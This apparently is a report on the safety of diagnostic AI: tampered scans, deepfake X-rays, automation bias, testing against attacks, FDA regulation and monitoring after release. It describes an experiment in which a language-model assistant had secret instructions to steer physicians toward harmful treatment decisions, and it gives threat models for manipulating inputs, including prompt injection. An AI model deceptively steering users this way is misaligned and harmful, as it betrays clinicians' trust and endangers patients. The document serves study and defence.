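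Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained networks to insert lung nodules into CT scans or remove them, then gave three radiologists 80 scans to diagnose without mentioning any tampering. On the 20 untouched scans, the radiologists had a combined sensitivity of 97% (29 of 30 readings) and specificity of 100% (30 of 30). On the 60 altered scans, measured against the patients' true state, sensitivity was 10% and specificity 1%. The radiologists recognised cancer in 9 of 90 readings where the networks had removed it, and correctly cleared the patient in 1 of 90 readings where the networks had inserted it.

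An AI model that had won a lung cancer competition did about as badly as the radiologists on the same scans, with a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 0%. Combining the model's readings with the radiologists' would have corrected almost nothing, because both relied on the same altered scans. An attack with invisible noise, by contrast, leaves the tumour visible to a specialist.

The team then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists recognised only two of 30 removals and reported five removals where nothing had changed. They did better with inserted cancers but were still deceived about 70% of the time.

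Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they entered at night while cleaning staff had the doors open and attached a small computer to the CT scanner's network connection in 30 seconds. The scans crossed the network unencrypted. The test showed that access was feasible at one hospital, although the team intercepted only the scan of a dummy.

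Image generators can now also produce whole X-rays of patients who do not exist. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of one set without knowing that it included fakes made by ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% said that some images were AI-generated. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) gives this figure as seven of the 17 radiologists.

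Once they knew that some images were synthetic, the radiologists classified 75% of that set correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. On a second set, with chest X-rays from a specialised generator, the average was 70%. Useful clues included overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs. Those clues may be of little use against an attacker who changes only one small region of a real patient's scan.

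### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives reasons with its answer, which might make a wrong answer easier to check or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

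Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the correct advice on the other three cases worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice that, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

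Warnings can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

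The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations. An attacker who alters the patient's record or image could also mislead the three checking models, and the light might then be green for the wrong answer.

### An assistant instructed to mislead

The errors in those trials were fixed in advance. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested an assistant that could argue for its errors in conversation. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injury or disease. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from one language model. The model had secret instructions to steer the physician towards the correct option for some decisions and towards a harmful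 option, agreed on beforehand by experts, for others. The researchers changed only these instructions, not the patient data.

| | Helpful instructions | Misleading instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 reported something. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

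Greater clinical experience gave no clear protection, but some physicians seem to have resisted much better than others. If the 2,485 decisions were split equally between the two sets of instructions, physicians made an average of about 5.5 decisions under each. If every decision had carried the same independent 49% risk of being harmful, only about five or six physicians would have made no harmful decisions, but 35 made none. Some of them may have had easier cases, or they may have had a better way of working, which would be useful to identify.

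The 47-point gap is between a misleading assistant and a helpful one, so it does not measure the harm relative to having no assistant. Physicians working alone would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. Hudes notes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the study used written cases and that the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. The study also tested a compromised assistant. Someone who alters a single scan usually causes one wrong result, whereas a model with hostile instructions can answer a doctor's objections. An attacker might achieve something similar through prompt injection.

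### Is a clinician in the loop enough?

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), clinicians are the last line of defence against algorithmic mistakes, whether oversight is mainly central or left to each hospital. Some evidence supports relying on them. In a working service in Aberdeen, senior readers recalled few of the women whose mammograms Mia had sent back for review, so they rejected nearly all its false alarms. The very experienced readers of brain scans did much the same.

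Clinicians also have information that the software may lack. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient's history and earlier images can quickly expose a scan swapped for another person's. These records help less when an attacker changes one region and leaves the surrounding anatomy intact, because the scan still matches the patient. Radiologists also expect to see a new nodule from time to time.

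A second reader helps most if the two readers make their errors independently. In that case, two radiologists who each find 67% of the cancers that the software has falsely cleared will together find 89%. But if both have seen the software's all-clear, they will tend to miss the same cancers. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, says that recent studies question the assumption that reader and software will catch each other's errors. It also warns of the opposite of automation bias, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. A hospital that frightened its staff into distrusting the software could miss true findings.

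Laboratory studies may overstate the danger. In most of these experiments, the readers had no earlier images or medical history, and physicians given written cases could not go back and examine the patient. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist might also question a harmful order before it reached the patient. The planted errors were also more frequent than a well-functioning product's errors should be, affecting 12 of 90 chest X-rays and half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial.

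Other features of these studies would make the danger look smaller than it is. The radiologists who read the chest X-rays often did so on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift, and the team had told them it would compare their performance. No patient could sue them, which may have made it easier to disagree with the software. Readers may also check less carefully after months of correct results than after an hour with a system, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

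How well a clinician can protect against the software's errors also depends on when its result arrives. When Mia acted as an extra reader in Aberdeen, its result came after the radiologists' decision, so a false all-clear could not lead them to dismiss a cancer they had seen. In the main workflow, a false all-clear could remove the second human reader, who might have noticed the error.

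## Testing before use: what studies, standards and regulators ask

A hospital can find many of these problems before the software affects patient care. Published studies usually estimate a model's general performance, but a hospital needs to know the sensitivity and specificity of one product at one threshold, on the inputs its own staff and patients will supply.

### Fixing the threshold first

The hospital or the maker should fix the threshold before anyone sees the test results. Suppose a team has scores from 26 people with the disease and sets the threshold at the third-lowest score. The system then flags 24 of the 26, which suggests a sensitivity of 92%, but it will probably flag a slightly smaller share of new patients with the disease. The 26 scores divide the scale into 27 gaps, and a new patient's score is on average equally likely to fall into any of them. Three of the gaps lie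 below the threshold, so the expected sensitivity is 24 of 27, or 89%. With so few cases, the true figure could be as low as 75%.

A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong if the data behind it are old, as happened with Google's mammography software in London. It is safer to set the threshold on recent local cases and test it on later ones.

A chatbot usually has no threshold, so testers should decide in advance on the model version, the wording of the request and the rule for turning a reply into a verdict. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the implied sensitivity was 48% or at least 87%, depending on which replies counted as a flag, so anyone who chose the rule after seeing the results could have reported either figure.

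### Enough diseased cases

In the skin-image experiment described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 4 of 26 melanomas, a sensitivity of 15.4%. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives the two ends of the confidence interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 6% to 34%. Among 200 melanomas, the model might therefore miss anywhere from 133 to 188.

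To estimate a sensitivity of about 84% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 205 people with the disease. If 1% of the people it screens have the disease, it must test about 20,500 people and find out which of them have it. Specificity is much easier to estimate, because testing 1,000 healthy people gives a margin of error of just over two points. A short local trial can therefore measure the false alarm rate well but provides very little information about missed findings.

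If there are too few cases, testers can add stored ones with known diagnoses. The added cases do not distort sensitivity if they resemble those the hospital will see, but testers must recalculate the positive predictive value for the real prevalence.

### Scanners, patient groups and unusual inputs

Testers should then repeat the measurement for each scanner, site and group of patients, using categories fine enough to reveal differences. For Google's software, comparing only manufacturers would have missed the gap between two Hologic models.

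Dividing the test cases into smaller groups leaves fewer diseased cases in each. If the software misses none of ten cancers in one group, its true miss rate there could still be 28%. Testing many groups also produces false warnings, because about one in 20 of the 95% intervals will exclude the true value by chance. A poor result in one small group is a good reason to collect more cases there before drawing a conclusion.

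The next step is to try unusual inputs that the hospital can expect, such as inked skin, close-up photographs, missing blood results or a relative's reassuring remark. Where possible, testers should make these changes to cases already in the test, because comparing each case with itself removes the differences between patients. Suppose an image-processing update lowers sensitivity from 84.1% to 69.1%, as in the hypothetical test. The 95% interval for the drop is 3 to 27 points if testers compare 100 diseased people before the update with another 100 after it, but 8 to 22 points if they process the same 100 people's images both ways. This is rarely possible with a new scanner, because few people have images from both the old and new machines.

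### Attacks with a stated limit

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, advise testers to state a precise and realistic threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can do. For a skin clinic, the attacker might be someone who can add a word to an image file, does not know the diagnosis and wants more moles removed. For an X-ray archive, it might be an employee who can change each pixel by up to 1% and run the software on trial images, but has no copy of the model. An error rate under attack means little without a threat model. In the experiments with substitute models described earlier, for example, the AUC on retinal photographs ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 depending on what the attacker had.

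Testers should also report false negatives and false positives separately. In the earlier example of the insurer and the dermatologist, both attacks produce the same AUC, and the same accuracy if the two groups of people are equally large, even though one attack leaves sick people untreated and the other leads to needless surgery.

### What goes wrong in attack tests

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray models, published from 2018 to 2021. All 16 used a single collection of images, nine tested only one network design, and only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model and its data.

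The team then attacked several models that can each report up to 18 findings. In the main comparison, no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The team measured how often each model's most probable label was right and how far its three most probable labels matched the correct top three. The table shows both measures for four of the models, with images from two public collections, NIH and PadChest.

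| Images used for training | Top label, NIH images | Top label, PadChest images | Top three, NIH images | Top three, PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 3.3% | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 19.5% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 12.1% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| All three collections | 4.8% | 8.6% | 32.1% | 37.7% |

The model trained on NIH images is the best of the four if testers use NIH images and count the top label, but the worst if they use PadChest images and count the top three labels. A vendor could therefore make this model look strong or weak by choosing the test. Network design also affects the results. Of two designs trained on all three collections, one did better on NIH images and the other on PadChest images.

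Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing collections makes models less robust, but this conclusion also depends on the measure. The mixed model has the second-best result for the top three labels on both sets of images in the table. In another of their attacks, a model ranked first by mean squared error even though its accuracy was zero for both the top label and the top three.

The main attack appears to have been too weak. When the researchers raised the limit on pixel changes from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy for the top three labels fell from 34.6% to 13%, but accuracy for the top label rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. As in the Nigerian audit, a looser limit should not have made the attack less damaging. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few to search so many possible changes.

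The attack on the mixed model has a similar problem. The model's top label was right for 4.8% of images when the researchers computed the changes to the images on the model itself, but for only 2.3% to 2.5% when they computed them on other models. An attacker with a copy of the mixed model could also use those other models, so 4.8% was not the worst case. This weakens the paper's claim that earlier studies exaggerated in reporting that such attacks nearly always succeed.

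A defence can look strong for the same reason. Some defences make the score respond erratically to small changes, so attacks that follow the gradients fail even though damaging changes still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can often find those changes another way. Only two of the 16 studies considered strong defences, and five others used weak or already broken ones. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which testers design to defeat the particular defence. The developers of the noise-based detector described earlier did not try one.

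A hospital cannot derive an operating point from these chest X-ray results, because they report only accuracy, which does not separate missed findings from false alarms. Some of the errors are ones the models would also have made on clean images. The reference labels are uncertain too, because radiologists disagree about X-rays and software extracted many of the labels from written reports.

### Testing clinicians and software together

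To measure the joint operating point of readers and software, researchers need to show readers correct results, false positives and false negatives from the software. They should also vary whether readers start with or without the software, so that practice does not distort the comparison.

Errors are hard to include in a study at a realistic rate because they are rare. In the hypothetical screening service, a radiologist would have to read 10,000 cases to see the 16 that the software wrongly cleared. Researchers therefore add diseased cases or plant errors, but readers may notice and become more suspicious than usual.

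As a compromise, a hospital can use such a set only to estimate how often clinicians recognise disease when the software flags it and when it does not. It can then run the software silently on ordinary cases to estimate the software's sensitivity, and combine the three figures using the formula for joint sensitivity given earlier. This estimate will still be too optimistic if clinicians become less careful once the software is in daily use.

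### Which software the FDA treats as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Since 2016, the law has excluded decision support that meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory signals, or patterns such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
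- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The conditions are law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This interpretation does not bind companies, which may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The agency issued this version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the January revision as a set of useful clarifications rather than a fundamental move towards deregulation.

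Software that looks for disease in mammograms, chest X-rays or ECGs is a medical device because it analyses images or signals. Software that analyses an ordinary photograph for a medical purpose is also a device, even if the photograph was taken for another reason. A sepsis alarm is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, which leaves little time to check the reasoning. FDA staff explained this at a March meeting, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

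The FDA regulates many risk scores more lightly. Software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test gives a single answer, so in the FDA's view it does more than support a decision. But the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if a single answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it as a device. A hospital could therefore set a threshold on a long-term risk score that the agency has never reviewed, and the hospital's own test might be the only check on how many patients the score misses.

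For software it does not regulate as a medical device, the FDA recommends that makers describe the data and validation studies and identify patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. It also recommends that the software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. These alerts would help with some unusual inputs, but none of the recommendations covers error rates under attack.

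The condition about independent review also assumes more than the evidence supports. The FDA acknowledges that automation bias increases when decisions are urgent. But physicians in the neurocritical care experiment still made many harmful decisions when the assistant was instructed to mislead them, even though they could question it. The FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that clinicians can review the reasoning, but it doesn't specifically recommend what that testing should demonstrate.

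### Chatbots

The rules for a chatbot depend on who will use it and for what. FDA staff said at the March meeting that a language model for clinicians may meet the independent review condition if it gives them enough information to check its advice. If it also meets the other conditions, it is not a device. A model is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose melanoma from a photograph.

Software that gives patients recommendations about a disease meets the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products under other policies. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the January guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. The regulatory status of a consumer chatbot marketed as a source of general health information is therefore less clear than that of software that reads mammograms.

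According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026), when a reading is outside the usual range, a wearable wellness product may tell its user that a professional evaluation could help. The notice may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or include a clinical threshold. But the product still needs a cut-off to trigger the notice, so it will produce false alarms and missed findings like any other alert. The FDA has not explained which ranges are appropriate.

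Sources also disagree on whether any regulated medical device on the US market uses generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that none does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a language-model product, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may be why others do not count it.

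### Guidance, drafts and proposals

Two other FDA documents on AI are not final guidance. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a 67-page draft that covers these devices from development through use. A final version is on the B-list of topics in the FDA's plan for device guidance. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence.

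| Document | Standing |
|---|---|
| The four conditions for excluding decision support | Law |
| Guidance on decision support, January 2026 | Final, not binding |
| Guidance on planned changes to AI devices, August 2025 | Not binding |
| Guidance on AI devices from development through use, January 2025 | Issued as a draft |
| Discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Request for comments |

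According to Innolitics, the discussion paper proposes ten areas of testing, one of which covers adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Excessive refusal would also count as a failure in that area, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing every request for an opioid. Another area covers both too little and too much urgency, and a third covers repeated runs and reworded questions. Makers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, because testing the underlying language model alone would not be enough.

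These proposals match much of the test described above, but they may change. The comment period runs until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before release covers only one version of the product and one group of patients. The firm sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under this policy. Its argument is reasonable for a new scanner, which changes many scores at once, but much weaker for attacks, because rare attacks barely change average performance.

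### Planning a threshold change

Makers sometimes need to move a threshold after release, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. A predetermined change control plan describes how a maker intends to change an AI device and assess those changes. RAPS (2024) reports that the FDA finalised guidance on these plans in December 2024 and added a section on version control. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the agency issued guidance under the same heading in August 2025. Knobbe Martens adds that this guidance, like the earlier version, creates no legal duties.

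For a threshold, a sensible plan would state the range within which the maker may move it, the data the maker will use, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The maker also needs a realistic way to check that the new threshold meets those minimums. Suppose the plan requires the 95% interval for sensitivity to lie above 80%, and the true sensitivity after the change is 84.1%. The maker would need results from about 300 people with the disease, which means about 30,000 people in a service where 1% have it. Patients would spend a long time with the wrong threshold if the maker waited for those results.

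The score-matching method described earlier could set a provisional threshold using images from a few hundred people, without their diagnoses, provided the mix of patients has not changed. The maker could then confirm the threshold as diagnoses arrive. Hospitals should record which threshold produced each result, because anyone investigating a missed cancer a year later will need that information.

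### Should attack tests be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing can point out that good results on clean images do not show how a model performs under attack. Hospitals usually cannot run the strongest tests because they have no copy of the model. The maker has one, but patients bear most of the harm if it does not run those tests. A standard test would also stop makers from choosing the images and measures that make their products look best, which is a real risk given the chest X-ray results.

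However, if a compulsory test uses the same published attack for every maker, some will build defences that stop that attack and little else. Regulators would have to update the test and let testers adapt it to each product, which would make the results harder to compare.

Others would put access control and network security first. Locked doors and encryption would have made it much harder for Mirsky and colleagues to intercept a hospital's CT scans, and they also protect against stolen records and swapped images. A more robust model would not have helped against the tumours the team's neural networks could insert, because those fooled radiologists too. Robust training may also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which a digital fingerprint does not affect.

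Testing on ordinary scanner changes may also prevent more harm than testing on attacks. In the hypothetical test, a scanner that lowers scores at one clinic in five causes one extra missed finding for every 33 people with the disease, compared with one for every 670 from a random attack on 1% of cases. If attacks are that rare, a hospital with a limited budget should test for scanner changes first.

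Access control cannot stop someone who is entitled to submit the input. A clinic can alter its own photographs before sending them to an insurer, and a patient can paste misleading text into a chatbot, without breaking into any system. Typing a false diagnosis into the corner of a skin image takes no special skill. The case for compulsory attack tests is therefore strongest for products that accept images or text from outside the hospital. Testing these products with planted words and instructions also takes few resources. For software that reads only images from the hospital's own scanners, encryption and digital fingerprints seem the better first investment.

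## Monitoring in use

A test before release covers the scanners, patients and software version in use at the time, so a hospital has to keep checking the system afterwards. The hospital can see some signals the same day, but it can't use them to count missed findings, which requires results that can take years to arrive.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input properties, such as scanner model or missing blood results | At once | A new kind of input |
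| Refusals and failed runs | At once | Inputs the system cannot handle |
| Clinician overrides | At once | Disagreement between staff and system |
| Distribution of scores | Days | A common shift |
| Alert or recall rate | Days to weeks | Cases crossing the threshold more or less often |
| Biopsy results | Weeks | Which flagged patients had the disease |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | Months to years | Some of the missed findings |

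### Signals available at once

Counting how often an algorithm runs can expose faults unrelated to its accuracy. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself, mostly to outline organs or process images. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because someone had changed the description of an MRI series and the routing software no longer recognised it. If this happened to a diagnostic system and the hospital counted only alerts, the lack of alerts would look as if the patients were healthy.

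Another Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each case looked unique. The team found the cause, large images and thin slices, only when it analysed the failures together at an annual review.

Hospitals can also track individual inputs. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronic patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The researchers suggest that the same change in a more influential input could have affected the model's final scores.

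Inputs may change without doing harm or altering a model's average performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's average AUC barely changed during the first wave. A detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones signaled a change, but with a delay. Neither the AUC nor the detector measures how many errors the model made at a given threshold.

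Such detectors may need many cases. In one of Kore and colleagues' simulations, which raised the share of men among the patients, the detector never gave a statistically significant signal with samples of 500 X-rays. With samples of 4,000, it gave one only once the increase reached 40%. A scanner that shifts every score should be much easier to detect. In the hypothetical test used throughout this report, a drop of 0.5 in every score would put the average for 50 people about 3.5 standard errors below normal.

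A change in how often clinicians override the software can be hard to interpret. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of monitoring two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the software's results in ten sessions over three months. The fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at one trust and stayed level at the other. Rising agreement could mean that readers had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking it. To tell which, a hospital would have to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of the accepted results.

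### Diagnoses that arrive late

A screening service usually does biopsies only on women it has recalled. If the software and the readers clear a woman with cancer, the service learns of the error when she develops symptoms or at her next mammogram, up to three years later. By then the hospital may have changed the scanner, the software and the threshold.

In radiology, a quicker substitute is to compare the software's output with the radiologist's final report. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry called Assess-AI that does this across hospitals, using a language model to extract the findings from each report. Members can compare their results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live at the time, with dozens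 more preparing to join.

A radiologist's report is most informative as a check on the software when the radiologist writes it before seeing the software's result. A report written afterwards is a weak check because it may share the software's error. In either case, the report won't reveal an alteration that deceives both the radiologist and the software.

### When treatment changes the outcome

When a model predicts a future event, a correct alert can later look false because treatment prevented the event. Suppose that 125 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate under standard care, and the system flags 200 patients, including 100 of the 125. Its sensitivity is 80%, and half its alerts are correct. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 100 deteriorations, 50 flagged patients and 25 others will still deteriorate. Sensitivity will then appear to be 67%, and only a quarter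 of the alerts will appear correct.

The distortion grows as clinicians come to trust the system and treat more of the patients it flags. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Patients with high scores tend to get more follow-up. The sepsis alerts described earlier could distort the records in the opposite direction by making false alarms look correct.

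A hospital could evaluate the model using only patients who received no extra treatment, but most of them have low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that overall measures such as the AUC can then give false warnings or delay real ones. They propose comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk at different times. If 20% of untreated patients with a score of 0.2 used to deteriorate and 30% do now, the model's calibration has probably changed.

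This works if the decision to treat depends only on the score and other recorded factors. It can also work if doctors use information that is not in the record, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Neither condition is easy to verify. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain for comparison, so a fault among high scores may go undetected for longer.

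### One month of screening

Suppose a service screens 5,000 women in a month, 40 of whom have cancer, and recalls exactly those the software flags. If each woman has the same independent chance *p* of recall, the monthly number of recalls among *n* women has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). At a 5% recall rate, the standard deviation is 15.4 recalls. For the 40 women with cancer, at a sensitivity of 85%, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 detected cancers.

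| Change | Usual number | New number | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 6% | 250 recalls | 300 recalls | 3.2 |
| Sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% | 34 cancers found | 30 cancers found | 1.8 |
| Someone suppresses ten recalls | 250 recalls | 240 recalls | 0.65 |

If the service investigates whenever the number of recalls differs from the usual number by more than three standard deviations, chance will cause a false warning about once in 370 months. A rise in the recall rate to 6% would trigger an investigation in its first month about 60% of the time. The fall in sensitivity would probably not trigger one, although it would leave cancer undetected in four more women every month.

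Even the figure of 1.8 is too high, because it assumes the service knows that 40 women have cancer. At the time, it knows only how many cancers it has found, and that number also depends on how many women with cancer attended. The monthly count has a standard deviation of about 5.8, so a drop of four is only 0.7 standard deviations. The total shortfall would reach three standard deviations only after about 19 months of such losses.

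The ten suppressed recalls would not noticeably change the recall rate. If all ten women had cancer, sensitivity would fall to 60%, which would be obvious once the missed cancers were diagnosed. Until then, the service would see 24 cancers instead of the usual 34, a drop of 1.7 standard deviations. An attacker could also create ten false alarms to keep the number of recalls the same. Monitoring totals is therefore poor at finding rare, targeted shifts, although it finds common ones well.

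### Separate sites and running totals

Monitoring each site separately can make a common kind of shift, one that affects a single site, easier to see. Suppose the 5,000 women attend five equally busy clinics, and a new scanner at one clinic raises its recall rate from 5% to 7%. That clinic's recalls rise by 2.9 standard deviations, but the total for all five rises by only 1.3. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring each site separately beat pooled monitoring by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score, which combines the share of real changes detected with the share of warnings that were correct. The sites were simulated, but the images came from real patients.

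A cumulative sum chart adds up evidence of a change after every case, so a service does not have to wait for the end of the month. Luis and colleagues used charts designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result. If the usual recall rate is 5%, doubling the odds raises it to 9.5%. Each recall adds 0.64 (the natural logarithm of 9.5/5) to the total, and each all-clear subtracts 0.05. The chart gives a warning if the total passes a preset limit.

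How quickly a chart detects a rise depends heavily on the size of the rise it is designed to detect. With these values, the total tends to fall at any recall rate below about 7%, so the chart would be slow to signal a rise from 5% to 6%. A service that wants to detect a rise that small needs a chart designed for it.

More charts also mean more false warnings. Luis and colleagues set each chart to give a false warning about 5% of the time and ran two charts for every finding that each product reports. Four charts gave a warning, and they accept that some of these warnings may be due to chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests that compare data from before and after release. With enough patients, however, such a test will also detect changes too small to matter. Among 100,000 women, a rise in the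 recall rate from 5.0% to 5.3% is more than four standard deviations.

### Finding a few altered cases

To find a handful of altered images, a hospital has to check individual cases. It can do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the image file. The scanner should sign the code or send it to a separate store, because an attacker who can replace both the image and its code will leave no mismatch. The hospital should check the code just before the model processes the image.

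Legitimate steps such as compression also change the file, so the hospital needs a provenance record that lists every program that changed the image, with the file's code before and after each change. For text, the record should show who wrote each passage and whether it came from the patient, a clinician or an outside document. Neither check shows that the original content was true.

Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier examinations can reveal that a known tumour has vanished without treatment or that the scan has been swapped. The comparison is less useful if an attacker removes a new cancer from a mammogram, because the altered image will then look much like the previous one.

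A second model helps if the attacker designed the changes for the first. It should have a different architecture and different training data, since attacks often carry over between similar models. But two models will disagree about ordinary cases too. If each flags 250 of the 5,000 women and only 100 women are flagged by both, the models disagree about 300. An attack that suppresses one model's flags for ten of those 100 raises the number of disagreements to 310, and staff would have to review all of them to find the ten. If someone has convincingly removed the tumour from the image, both models will probably give the same wrong answer.

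Radiologists can audit a random sample without knowing how an attack works. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that software calls normal. This would be valuable where no one else looks at those images, but catching rare errors takes a large sample. If an attacker hides ten cancers among 4,760 women whose mammograms the software cleared, an audit of 5% has a 40% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, radiologists would have to read about 26%, or more than 1,200 mammograms. If they found only one of the cancers, they might also mistake it for an ordinary error by the software.

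Access logs can narrow the search. At the Mayo Clinic, an unexpected jump in the use of one algorithm's results came from a single new user who had confused them with another algorithm's. Such logs could also show that one account had opened the ten altered images, or had submitted many nearly identical versions of an image to see how the score changed. An archive's log would not show an attacker who intercepted the scan on its way from the scanner, as Mirsky and colleagues did.

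These checks complement each other, and a hospital can run some of them on every case. Software can compare fingerprints automatically, but a radiologist has to spend time on each audited image. It makes sense to concentrate audits on cases where someone would gain from a particular result, such as images that decide a payment, while still choosing some cases at random.

### Responding to a warning

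Before any warning occurs, a hospital should decide who can change the threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting thresholds locally when needed, but recalibrating a product only where recalibration is supported and legally permissible. One workable rule is that a named clinician and the maker must both check a change on recent local cases before approving it. Any named clinician should be able to suspend the software without further approval, because waiting for a committee could expose hundreds more patients to errors.

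In its new practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, the American College of Radiology asks hospitals to define stop rules, which set out in advance when staff will stop using a product. The right rule depends on the product's role. If software that acts as an extra reader starts to flag too many women, the service can tolerate a few days of unnecessary reviews while it investigates. But the service should immediately return to two human readers if software that replaces a second reader starts to flag too few.

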